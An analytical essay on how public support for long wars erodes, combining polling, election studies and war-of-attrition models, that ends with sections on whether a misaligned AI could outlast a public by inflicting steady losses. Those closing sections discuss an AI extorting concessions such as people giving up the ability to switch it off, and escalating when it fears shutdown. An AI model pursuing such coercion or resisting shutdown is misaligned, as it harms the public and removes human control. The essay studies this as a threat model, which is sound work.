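The gaps depend on which dates are used. In January 1951, soon after China entered the Korean War, Gallup found that Americans favoured pulling out by almost three to one. The gap is two and a half years if counted from then, although the demand to leave faded once the front line stabilised. The first American majority to call the Iraq War a mistake was also short-lived. If the count starts instead in June 2006, when 51% called the war a mistake, the gap falls to five and a half years.

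President Nixon began withdrawing troops from Vietnam in mid-1969, less than a year after a majority of Americans first called the war a mistake. But about 21,000 of the 58,220 American deaths came after the end of 1968. In Iraq, about four-fifths of American deaths came after June 2004, when a majority first called that war a mistake.

### Why leaders respond late

In 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that support for a war in Vietnam would fall as casualties rose, as it had in Korea. Lorell and Kelley (1985), in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, used documents and interviews with 13 policymakers to find out why the Johnson administration ignored him. Ball's colleagues thought that public support was strong and that the importance of the cause would sustain it. They also expected far fewer casualties than the war caused.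 Johnson worried more about provoking China and losing his domestic programmes in Congress.

By 1967, civilian officials in the Defense Department were blaming casualties for much of the fall in support. After the Tet Offensive, many prominent figures concluded that the public would no longer support an open-ended war. In March 1968 Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run again.

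Lorell and Kelley conclude that falling support had become decisive. The officials gave their interviews in 1982, knowing how the war had ended, so they may have exaggerated how clearly they had seen the problem. But Johnson acted five months before a majority called the war a mistake, so a leader's fear of losing public support can evidently change policy before an election does.

A war can continue long after voters turn against it, partly because they can reject a policy without choosing the terms of peace. Eisenhower reached an armistice in Korea six months after taking office. Nixon also took over an unpopular war, but he spent four years seeking a settlement that would keep South Vietnam's government in place. In November 2006, voters angry about Iraq helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress, and two months later Bush announced that he was sending more troops. That spring Congress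 passed a bill with a timetable for withdrawal, but Bush vetoed it. A 2008 agreement between his government and Iraq set the final date for leaving.

### What Congress can do

Legislators become more willing to oppose the president as war deaths mount. Schorpp and Finocchiaro analysed 50 years of votes in Congress and estimated that the president has a 56% chance of winning a House vote in peacetime, when the public is focused on domestic issues. The chance rises to 85% when the public's main concern is a war with few deaths, but that advantage disappears as battle deaths increase. In the Senate, the president's success rate drops from 85% to 66%. Their data include only three wars, and the Gulf War was very short, so most of the evidence comes from Vietnam and the wars after 2001. The pattern might reflect the length of those wars as much as the number of deaths.

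Voting against a president does not by itself stop a war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must withdraw forces after 60 days unless Congress approves their use. When the deadline for the Iran war arrived, Trump said it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). A ceasefire was in effect, but the naval blockade continued.

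In June, the House approved a resolution to halt the war by 215 to 208, with four Republicans joining every Democrat who voted. Gregory Meeks, the resolution's sponsor, said Republicans felt pressure at home over the cost of food and petrol (Iran Herald's *Trump faces jolt as US House passes resolution*). The Senate then passed a resolution by 50 to 48, but it lacked the force of law (The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026)). In September, the House voted for a third time to end the war, by 220 to 204, but a veto was likely (Associated Press' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026)). On 19 November, the Senate rejected another resolution by 48 to 51 (The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026)).

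Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress, so a president needs only 34 loyal senators to defeat a binding resolution. Refusing to fund a war is a stronger tool, because new spending needs majorities in both chambers. But members who refuse risk being accused of abandoning troops in the field. Congress did not cut off money for combat in Indochina until mid-1973, after the ceasefire in Vietnam.

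### Casualties and the 2004 election

Bush won re-election in November 2004 with 50.8% of the vote, after more than 1,000 Americans had died in Iraq. Many commentators concluded that the war had not hurt him. Karol and Miguel, in *The Electoral Cost of War*, tested this by comparing the change in his vote between 2000 and 2004 across the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In its simplest form, their equation was

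change in Bush's vote share = α + γ × casualties per 100,000 residents

Here casualties are the dead and wounded, including some dead contractors, and α is the change common to every state. Karol and Miguel estimate γ at −0.60 percentage points. The average state had 3.39 casualties per 100,000 residents, so casualties lowered Bush's vote share by about two points, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 3.5 points. They estimate that without the casualties he would have won 52.6% of the national vote and four more states.

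States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for other reasons. To check, Karol and Miguel added casualties from about nine months after the election, which could not have affected the vote. If those other reasons explained the result, these later casualties should have predicted the vote too, but their estimated effect was close to zero. However, the difference between the effects of earlier and later casualties was significant only at the 90% confidence level.

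Casualties hurt Bush mainly in states that already leaned against him. Outside the South, he lost 0.86 points for each additional casualty per 100,000 residents, while in the South casualties had no detectable effect. Similarly, in Boettcher and Cobb's experiment, reports of American deaths affected only students who had not voted for him. Calling up reservists didn't lose him votes, even though it disrupted far more families than deaths did.

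County results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because counties with more deaths did not turn against Bush any more than other counties did. Karol and Miguel suggest that people react to deaths anywhere in their state, since nearly half of the home-state newspaper articles about a dead soldier appeared outside the soldier's local media market. That is plausible, but a few unusual places can also distort a comparison of 51. Leaving out Vermont and Hawaii reduces the estimate by almost a third, though it remains distinguishable from zero.

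The comparison also can't detect effects that were the same in every state. Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver thought the war had helped Bush on balance. Their view and Karol and Miguel's could both be right if his advantage on security won him more votes nationally than casualties lost him in individual states.

### Whom voters blame

By the 2006 midterms the damage was easier to see. UC Davis reports that Gartner and Segura found that members of Congress lost votes if their districts had suffered disproportionate casualties in the weeks before the election. Kriner and Shen found that in that year's Senate races, Republican incumbents did worse in counties with more deaths. Musgrave reports in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* that a large difference in a county's death count (two standard deviations) lowered their vote share by more than two points. Most counties had not lost anyone in the war,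 so the estimate depends on a minority of counties.

Republicans had started the Iraq war and were still in power, so neither study can show whether voters blamed them for starting it or for continuing it. The war in Afghanistan makes it possible to separate blame for starting a war from blame for continuing it, because a Republican president began it and Democrats were running it by 2010. *Who is Held Accountable?* (Kim and Grose 2013) found that local deaths reduced the Democratic vote that year in House seats held by Democrats, but had no effect in seats held by Republicans. The losses came as much from people not voting as from people switching parties.

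President Obama had also sent more troops to Afghanistan, so voters may have been blaming Democrats for the escalation rather than for being in power. Kim and Grose cite contrary work by the political scientist Sarah Croco, who found that the public does not punish leaders who had no connection to the start of a war. If she is right, a new leader from another party can withdraw with less political damage than the one who chose to fight. Either way, a president who inherits a war has a reason to end it before voters blame them for its deaths.

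### The war with Iran and the 2026 midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 elections decisively and gained seven Senate seats, according to projections in ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). Vice President JD Vance blamed the Republican defeat on the Iran war. Trump called this "largely true because it drove gasoline up a little bit" (Madhani, Sanders and colleagues, *After midterm loss, Trump is left to weigh his next move*, 2026).

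In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, about six in ten said that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. About a third called the war crucial to their vote for Congress, while roughly half said the same about the cost of living or corruption. MacKinnon (2026), in *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout*, reports more detailed figures from NBC's exit poll: 34% called the war crucial, 40% a major factor and 19% a minor one. The share of voters influenced by the war could therefore be reported as 34%, 74% or 93%, depending on which answers are counted. The similar wording and results suggest that AP and NBC used the same survey, so their figures probably don't confirm each other.

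These figures don't show how many votes the war changed. Many people who called it crucial would have voted for Democrats anyway. About eight in ten Republican voters thought the war was right, but that group would not include people who had left the party over the war and voted for Democrats. To estimate the loss, we would need to know how the same people voted in 2024. The president's party also usually struggles in midterm elections (Catalini and Sloan, 2026, *Republicans face a midterm verdict as Iran war drags on*).

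American casualties are very unlikely to have been the main cause of the defeat. The 888 dead and wounded counted by late October amount to about 0.26 per 100,000 Americans. At Karol and Miguel's rate, that would have reduced the Republican vote by less than 0.2 points. Any large effect must have come from something else, most likely higher prices or a general dislike of the war. The survey may understate the war's importance, because some voters who named the cost of living were reacting to fuel prices that the war had raised. Researchers could test this by comparing similar places where households spend different amounts on petrol.

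Brian Haggerty, a former intelligence analyst, told Madhani and colleagues that the election might also leave Trump feeling less restrained, now that "the political damage is done". Oil traders seemed to expect otherwise, since crude prices fell to a two-month low the day after the vote.

### Russia's losses since 2022

Russia has lost far more soldiers in Ukraine than the United States lost in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq combined, but its government has kept fighting. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million military casualties by the end of 2025, including 275,000 to 325,000 deaths. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in nine years in Afghanistan.

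The estimate of Russian deaths in Ukraine is uncertain because the Russian government does not publish its losses. The BBC and the Russian news outlet Mediazona count only deaths they can confirm by name from obituaries, graves and official notices. They had found more than 150,000 by the end of 2025. Experts consulted by the BBC think such a list captures between 45% and 65% of deaths, implying a total of at least 230,000 to 330,000. This range agrees fairly well with the first estimate, but both are now too low because fighting has continued through 2026.

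In August 2025, 78% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, that they supported their armed forces' actions. Yet 66% wanted peace talks and 27% wanted to continue the war. As in Ukraine, wanting talks doesn't necessarily mean accepting the other side's terms.

Russians can go to prison for criticising the war, so some probably hide their views from pollsters. Early in the invasion, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tested for this with a list experiment. Respondents said how many items on a list they supported, but not which ones, and only some of them saw a list that included the war. The difference between the two groups' average answers put support for the war at 53%, compared with 68% when people were asked directly. This suggests that direct polls overstate support considerably, although the experiment used an online sample and took place before most of the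 deaths.

Even a large Russian majority for peace would have few ways to affect policy. The authorities barred the anti-war candidate Boris Nadezhdin from the 2024 presidential election, and they have shut down most independent news organisations. The government recruits heavily among prisoners and offers large bonuses to volunteers, many of them from poorer regions. When it called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. It has since avoided another call-up on that scale, which suggests that it fears the public's reaction to some burdens. Russians may tolerate heavy losses partly because most families can expect to avoid them.

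Authoritarian governments sometimes abandon costly wars. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan by 1989, but he had not started that war and wanted better relations with the West. Vladimir Putin started the war in Ukraine himself and may see defeat as a threat to his rule.

### The war of attrition

A government that expects its opponent to tire first is in what game theorists call a war of attrition. Losses mount for both sides until one quits and the other takes the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in the 1970s to study contests between animals.

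Let V be the value a side places on the prize and c be what it loses in each month of fighting. Neither side can win by force, and each ignores what it has already lost. A side's quitting rate, h, is the chance per month that it gives up if it is still fighting.

For side i, another month costs cᵢ and brings a chance hⱼ of winning a prize worth Vᵢ, because side j might quit. If that chance were worth more than the cost, i would stay. If it were worth less, i would leave at once. Side i is willing to leave its decision to chance only if the two are equal:

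hⱼ × Vᵢ = cᵢ, so hⱼ = cᵢ / Vᵢ

By the same reasoning, side i's quitting rate is hᵢ = cⱼ / Vⱼ. These rates form a mixed equilibrium, in which each side picks a random time to quit and neither could do better by changing its plan alone.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but A pays 5 a month and B pays 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per month | 5 | 1 |
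| Quitting rate per month | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of winning | 83% | 17% |

The war lasts about 17 months on average. B has the lower costs, but it quits five times as often as A and usually loses.

This odd result arises because each side must be indifferent between quitting and staying. A loses 5 a month, so it takes a 5% chance of B quitting to make another month worthwhile for A. B loses so little that a 1% chance of A quitting is enough. Each side's quitting rate therefore depends on the other side's losses. If A's monthly loss doubled to 10, A would quit no more often, but B would quit twice as often. The equation describes what each side must expect for the contest to continue, so it does not imply that suffering makes a country more determined.

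The same game also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately. If A is sure that B will hold out for more than 20 months, A should leave at once, because the losses from 20 months of fighting would equal the value of the prize to it. B should leave at once only if it is sure that A will hold out for more than 100 months. The model doesn't determine which belief will prevail, but B's threat to fight for 20 months is easier to believe than A's threat to fight for 100.

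### When an opponent might never quit

Real governments don't know how much the other side is suffering from the war or how much it values winning. They learn by fighting, since a side that keeps fighting for a long time is more likely to suffer less from the war or value winning more. Even a little of this uncertainty can reverse the result of the example.

Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being committed, meaning that it will never quit, perhaps because it is fanatical or its leaders might not survive a defeat. Otherwise it is flexible and weighs costs as before. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analyzed such contests in a 2000 article on bargaining.

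The longer a side keeps fighting, the more likely it looks to be committed, because only flexible sides ever quit. B quits at an overall rate of 5% a month, so if it is still fighting after about 92 months, everyone can be sure that it is committed. At A's rate of 1% a month, the same certainty would take about 461 months.

A flexible A has no reason to keep fighting once it knows that B will never quit, so it must quit by month 92. It quits too slowly to meet that deadline unless it usually gives up at the very start. The chance that A quits immediately is 97.5%. If it doesn't, B concludes that A has a 40% chance of being committed, and the contest continues at the same quitting rates as before.

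The side with higher costs, A, now nearly always yields first. To avoid this disadvantage, A would have to seem 40% likely at the start to be committed, compared with 1% for B. If only one side might be committed, the other quits immediately, however small that chance is and whatever the costs.

A government therefore gains from appearing unable to quit. This is hard for a democracy because its opponents can read its polls and know when it votes. Before the midterms, the Trump administration seems to have tried to use the electoral calendar to its advantage. Officials in the Middle East told Madhani and colleagues that the administration had warned Iran that Iran's leverage would shrink after the vote, when Trump would have little left to lose. An approaching election may encourage an opponent to wait, but less so if the president will be freer afterwards.

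The model represents each country as a single decision-maker and excludes partial settlements. It also assumes that neither side can destroy the other's army, so it is a better guide to stalemates and insurgencies than to wars that end in conquest.

### Why powerful countries lose small wars

In the 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that weak opponents beat great powers by exhausting their political will. An insurgency doesn't threaten the great power's survival, while the insurgents may be fighting for everything they have. They don't need to win battles as long as they avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses. In time, people in the stronger country begin to question whether the war is worth fighting. France, for example, left Algeria in 1962 even though its army had largely defeated the rebels in the field.

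Mack's account fits Algeria and Vietnam well, but he chose cases in which the great power had lost. Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied a much larger set of wars between unequal opponents and found that the stronger side had won about 70% of them since 1800, although weaker sides won slightly more than half of those fought after 1950. He objected that an imbalance of interests can't explain why some strong sides win and others lose, since it exists in almost every such war. Britain, for example, defeated a communist insurgency in Malaya in the 1950s although its survival was never at risk. Arreguín-Toft thought the result depended more on whether the weaker side could avoid the stronger one's preferred way of fighting.

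Steven Rosen argued in 1972 that power in war depends on both the ability to hurt the enemy and the willingness to suffer, so a weaker side can win by outlasting a stronger one. For example, a strong state might kill ten enemy soldiers for each one it loses, but accept only a twentieth as many deaths as its enemy will. It would reach its limit first, even if it won every battle. But when Rosen compared the two sides in past wars, the one with more revenue usually won, so willingness to suffer can make up for weakness but usually doesn't.

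Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) distinguishes aims that an army can achieve by force, such as seizing territory or removing a government, from aims that require the enemy to change its behaviour. When an aim depends on compliance, the enemy can refuse for as long as it can endure the war, so a major power cannot easily predict what winning will require. Sullivan examined 122 military operations by major powers since 1945 and found that they failed most often when their aims depended on the enemy's compliance.

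This is better evidence than a list of famous defeats because it includes successes. But governments may choose more ambitious aims when they expect an easy war, which would make those aims look riskier than they are. Still, the distinction fits the war with Iran. The United States could destroy ships and missile factories by force, but a lasting end to Iran's nuclear programme or its threats to shipping requires Iran's cooperation. Navy escorts have got oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz again without that cooperation, but only while the escorts continue.

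### Do democracies tire faster?

In *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (1998), Scott Bennett and Allan Stam studied wars between states since 1816. They found that democracies were more likely than other countries to win short wars, but that this advantage faded as a war continued. After roughly a year and a half, democracies became more likely to settle for a draw or accept defeat. This finding is the most direct statistical support for a strategy of outlasting a democracy.

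Bennett and Stam's finding doesn't show that public opinion caused the decline. Democracies tend to choose wars they expect to win quickly, so their long wars are often the ones they misjudged. Few democracies have fought long wars between states, and Britain won two of the longest. The study also excludes most insurgencies, where outlasting an opponent is more common. The finding is a reasonable basis for expecting a democracy to seek a way out of an inconclusive war, but not for predicting when it will.

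The dates for Korea, Vietnam and Iraq also suggest that an opponent trying to outlast a democracy may face several more years of fighting after the democracy's public turns against the war. The government can escalate during those years, as Bush did in Iraq in 2007, and the opponent's leader may die before the troops leave, as Saddam Hussein did.

### The search for a breaking point

American commanders in Vietnam also tried to outlast their opponent. They hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the southern insurgents could replace them. They never managed this for long, because about 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year and communist forces could often limit their losses by avoiding battle.

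The heavy losses didn't break the communist leadership's will either. In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980), Mueller compared communist battle deaths with those in other wars since 1816. Even after a large allowance for inflated body counts, the communists had lost about twice the share of their population that Japan did in the Second World War. Few countries in his data had accepted such losses. He concluded that American leaders had misjudged an extraordinary opponent, since most others would have given up earlier.

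North Vietnam did make concessions. In the autumn of 1972, after its spring offensive had failed and American bombing had resumed, it stopped demanding that South Vietnam's president be removed before a ceasefire. Its losses seem to have changed its terms and timing but not its aim of uniting the country. Nobody polled the North Vietnamese public, and the government jailed critics, so Mueller's figures show what a determined leadership could impose but not how many deaths ordinary people were willing to accept.

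If deaths alone determined each country's breaking point, countries with similar losses should behave similarly. The rough figures below count only military deaths.

| Country or side | Military deaths | Share of population | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1914–18 | 1.4 million | 3.5% | Kept fighting and won |
| Germany, 1914–18 | 2.0 million | 3% | Sought an armistice |
| Communist side in Vietnam | 500,000–600,000 | 2.5–3% | Kept fighting and won |
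| Russia, 1914–17 | 1.8 million | 1% | Army and state collapsed |
| Russia in Ukraine, to end of 2025 | 275,000–325,000 | 0.2% | Still fighting |
| United States in Vietnam | 58,220 | 0.03% | Withdrew |

The number of deaths doesn't explain which countries gave up. Russia collapsed in 1917 after losing a much smaller share of its people than France, and the United States left Vietnam after losses that were very small by the standards of the First World War.

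### Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918

Russia had suffered terrible defeats by 1917, but bread shortages in the capital, Petrograd, set off the revolution that March. Strikers and women queuing for food filled the streets, and the garrison mutinied when officers ordered it to fire on them. The tsar's generals then advised him to abdicate. The government could no longer fight on once soldiers stopped obeying it and its own elite stopped supporting it.

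The new Provisional Government stayed in the war and launched an offensive that summer. The offensive failed, and soldiers deserted in large numbers, many of them hoping for a share of the land that peasants were seizing at home. The Bolsheviks promised peace, took power in November and signed an armistice the following month. Many Russians had wanted peace for some time, but it came only after a group prepared to accept very harsh terms took control of the state.

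Germany also suffered severe hunger, mostly because of the Allied blockade and failures in its own food system. Hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike in January 1918, but the army kept fighting. That spring it launched offensives that many soldiers believed would end the war. When the offensives failed, the Allies pushed the Germans back and took about 385,000 prisoners between mid-July and November. Historians still disagree about how many of those soldiers surrendered on their own initiative and how many followed officers who had decided to surrender.

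At the end of September, Germany's ally Bulgaria left the war, and General Erich Ludendorff told the government to seek an armistice. Sailors at Kiel mutinied when their admirals planned a last battle, and revolt spread across the country within days. The revolution came after the request for an armistice, so it did not cause the military defeat, although German nationalists later claimed it had. Defeat at the front convinced people that further sacrifice was pointless, and years of hunger had left them with little loyalty to the government.

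France came close to a crisis of its own in 1917. After a disastrous offensive that April, soldiers in about half of the army's divisions mutinied. Most would defend their trenches but refused to make more hopeless attacks. General Philippe Pétain had some of the leaders shot, but he also suspended large offensives and gave the men better food and more leave. Discipline recovered. By the summer of 1918, around 10,000 American soldiers were arriving in France each day, so the French, though as exhausted as the Germans, could now expect to win.

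## Could an AI outlast a public's initial rally?

Suppose an AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of the people who built it or live alongside it. It can harm people but can't defeat them outright. It makes a demand and inflicts losses that are small each month but never stop. People rally against it at first, and the AI waits for them to tire and press their leaders to give in, much as North Vietnam's leaders waited for Americans to tire.

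No study has tested whether an AI could outlast a public's initial rally. Both sides argue by analogy, mostly with wars between people, and bargaining theory helps show where the analogy might fail. Researchers have watched AI models play national leaders in simulated crises, but nobody has measured how a public responds to months of pressure from an AI.

### What writers on AI conflict assume

The philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the fullest account of such a war, assumes AI systems that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. Outlasting public support is also a strategy for systems in this middle range, because an AI that could simply take what it wanted would not need to wait for public opinion to change.

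In Goldstein's model, two sides can either divide a prize or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of it. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, humanity can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the prize from fighting, and the AI can expect 24%. Both would therefore do better under any peaceful split that gives humanity between 56% and 76%. Goldstein argues that they might fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or doubt that the other side would keep its word.

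This model treats humanity as a single rational party. Humanity's losses make war less attractive to it, but they can't divide its leaders or gradually change its mind, so the model leaves out war weariness.

Two economic models of bargaining between AI and humans have the same gap, since they cover how much an AI would take but not how long people would resist. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) finds that an AI far more powerful than people would take some of their output but not all of it, provided it had a stake in what they would produce later. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that an AI with strong bargaining power can push people below the baseline for mutual benefit, even if it depends on them completely.

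### How long an AI could keep going

An AI has no voters and no bereaved families, so only the human side would face the pressures that build up in a democracy during a long war. The AI might also value a concession in ten years as much as one today, in which case it would lose little by waiting. And if people came to believe that it would never quit, they might see no point in holding out, like a player facing a committed opponent in the game theory model called the war of attrition.

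However, patience only helps an AI that survives. An AI needs electricity and hardware, and probably people who help it, knowingly or not. It can lose all of these even if nobody mourns the losses. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it may be in more of a hurry than an elected government.

If people have the same chance, q, each month of finding and disabling the AI, its chance of lasting n months is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table applies this to the lengths of two American wars, counting Vietnam from the build-up of March 1965 to the ceasefire.

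| Monthly chance of disabling the AI | Chance it lasts 37 months (Korea) | Chance it lasts 94 months (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 3% | 32% | 6% |
| 10% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Even an AI with unlimited patience would therefore probably fail to outlast a public as slow to give up as Americans were in Vietnam, unless it was very hard to disable. It would have to survive longer than people can hold out, and the history of American wars suggests that governments hold out for years after the initial rally has faded.

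The monthly chance of disabling the AI would change over time. It would tend to rise as attacks gave investigators more evidence, and if people used the time to repair damage, build defences and cut off whatever the AI depends on. It would tend to fall if the AI became more capable and less dependent on human help. A slow campaign would favour whichever side improved faster, and nobody can say in advance which that would be.

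### Whether yielding would end the attacks

People have a reason to give in only if they think it will stop the losses. Suppose they expect L more deaths if they refuse. If they yield, they give up something they value at D deaths, and there is a chance r that the AI keeps its promise to stop. If it breaks the promise, B more deaths follow. Yielding is the better choice when

D + (1 − r) × B < L

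The table shows how much people must trust the AI before yielding makes sense, if they expect 1,000 deaths from refusing.

| Value of what they give up | Trust needed if a broken promise leads to 1,000 deaths | Trust needed if it leads to 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 0% | Above 50% |
| 100 deaths | Above 10% | Above 55% |
| 300 deaths | Above 30% | Above 65% |
| 800 deaths | Above 80% | Above 90% |

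A modest demand is easy to accept if granting it wouldn't make the AI more dangerous. People asked to give up something they value as much as 100 lives should then agree, even if they think the AI will probably break its word. But if the concession would double the harm the AI could do later, they should refuse to give up even something worthless to them, unless they think the AI is more likely than not to keep its word.

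Many of the demands an AI seems likely to make would have this drawback. Goldstein's examples are an AI that wants the freedom to improve itself and one that wants people to give up the ability to switch it off. Agreeing to either demand would shift power to the AI, which could then ask for more.

Power may also shift without any concession, because AI systems keep improving. If the AI's chance of victory in Goldstein's model rose from 30% to 70%, the share humanity could expect from fighting would fall from 56% to 24%, and the AI could renegotiate an earlier agreement on much better terms for itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes the same problem in two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, but if they don't, the next agreement reflects its new strength. The AI's promise is therefore more believable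 if people can still stop it from growing stronger.

If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they might fight harder now, while they can still win, as Goldstein expects a declining power to do. Or they might conclude that they will eventually lose and see no point in further deaths. Americans were more willing to accept deaths in Iraq when they expected success, which makes the second reaction plausible. But that finding may not apply to a war against an AI, because Americans in 2004 did not believe that losing would put Iraqis in charge of the United States.

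An AI's promises might also be hard to enforce. Enemies in ordinary wars sometimes spare each other's civilians because both have civilians to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians or cities, so people would have no way to retaliate in kind if it broke a promise. They could still threaten to withhold things the AI needs, but that threat would weaken as the AI became self-sufficient.

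Some coercers solve this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is more effective if the criminals can credibly promise to restore the data. It also warns that technology that helped AI systems make binding promises would help them make believable threats. An AI whose promises people could verify might therefore be better at extortion than one they had reason to distrust.

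Even if the AI kept its promise, a different AI system, or people using one, could make further demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in encourages more extortion, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost much more than that. For example, if every payment had an 80% chance of bringing another demand of the same size, the victim would pay $50,000 on average. Governments that thought this way might refuse even a small concession, but citizens who are suffering now may care less about setting a precedent.

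### A public that can't withdraw

Polls in which Americans wanted to bring troops home are a poor guide to how people would respond if an AI attacked them at home. Americans could end their losses in Vietnam by leaving, and withdrawal usually meant giving up an aim abroad while they themselves stayed safe. People attacked at home have nowhere to withdraw to, so they can stop the attacks only by defeating the AI or conceding.

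Ukraine is a better comparison. Most people there still wanted to fight on in late 2026, after years of attacks at home. If people believed an AI threatened human control of their country, they might react as Ukrainians do to the prospect of a government run from Moscow.

But people might not see a modest demand that way. Ukrainians and Americans both objected to some concessions much less than to others, so if an AI asked for little, the public might see little reason to keep suffering. People would also have to notice when a small concession would shift a lot of power, and voters can easily disagree about such long-term consequences.

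Research on terrorism suggests how people respond to violence at home from an opponent too weak to conquer them. In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7% of their policy aims. He argued that people infer from a group's violence that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it demands, so they don't believe concessions would satisfy it. An AI would probably face at least as much suspicion. However, weak groups with extreme aims are especially likely to turn to terrorism, and they might have failed with other tactics too.

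Evidence from Israel is less reassuring, because it shows that violence at home can make a public more willing to concede. The economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared places that had suffered different numbers of attacks and found that attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory. This was true only up to a point, after which further attacks had the opposite effect. However, the Israelis were considering concessions to an opponent whose aims they had debated for decades, and no public could have debated a hostile AI's aims for that long.

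Slow, steady losses could also work against the AI, because they may reduce support less each month and people may get used to them.

Much would depend on political leaders. If they agreed that nobody should negotiate with a hostile AI, Berinsky's work on elite cues suggests that most of the public would follow. But they might not agree for long. Some would probably argue that the demand was reasonable or the threat exaggerated, and others would blame their rivals for letting the AI get out of control. The initial rally could also be weak, as it was at the start of the war with Iran, if people disputed whether an AI was responsible. But that doubt would also hinder the AI, since people can't give in to its demands if they don't know who is attacking them.

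Early confidence might not last either. Goldstein expects many people to overestimate their chances of winning because they think of AI as a docile tool. This overconfidence would help sustain resolve at first, but a public that expected an easy win could lose heart quickly if months passed without one.

### AI models in simulated crises

A patient, unyielding AI would seem less plausible if current AI models readily made concessions under pressure. The best-known evidence on this comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns.

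On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack. Eight were concessions, the mildest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions.

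Coercion didn't work well on the models either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats, signals and strikes that Payne could follow up. In the game closest to a slow war of endurance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns. One side lost territory gradually throughout but neither conceded nor went beyond nuclear signalling.

The rules probably explain much of this stubbornness. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player that made concessions while its opponent kept up the pressure would lose territory. The instructions also warned that backing down would make allies defect in one scenario, and that defeat would destroy the regime in another. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler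 possibility is that they understood the game. People might have played it the same way, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

The models also had very little to endure. Their armies suffered losses, but the models answered to no public, and the longest game lasted 40 turns. Refusing to concede in such a game shows that a model can keep choosing firm actions when the rules reward them, but not that an AI would bear real losses for years or that a human public would give in first.

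We may learn more about patience from Payne's results on deadlines. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some with much higher stakes. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down would also face a deadline, and might escalate sharply instead of waiting for people to tire.

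### How much depends on the set-up

Later experiments show that small changes in the set-up can make models much more or less aggressive. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute but let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found a way out of the crisis. They did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

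League and Dawson suspect that a model's objectives matter more than its general disposition, though they acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text that contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. If League and Dawson are right, models don't cling to a position for its own sake. That is only partly reassuring, because an AI that set out to coerce people would by definition have an objective.

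A much larger test found less nuclear use than Payne's tournament, in which 95% of games included a tactical nuclear strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

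The underlying behaviour differs less than these numbers do. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, scenarios and rules.

The benchmark also gives the clearest sign that models can compromise. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. For arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, models chose the extra option in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's finding that models never made concessions may therefore be due more to his game than to the models.

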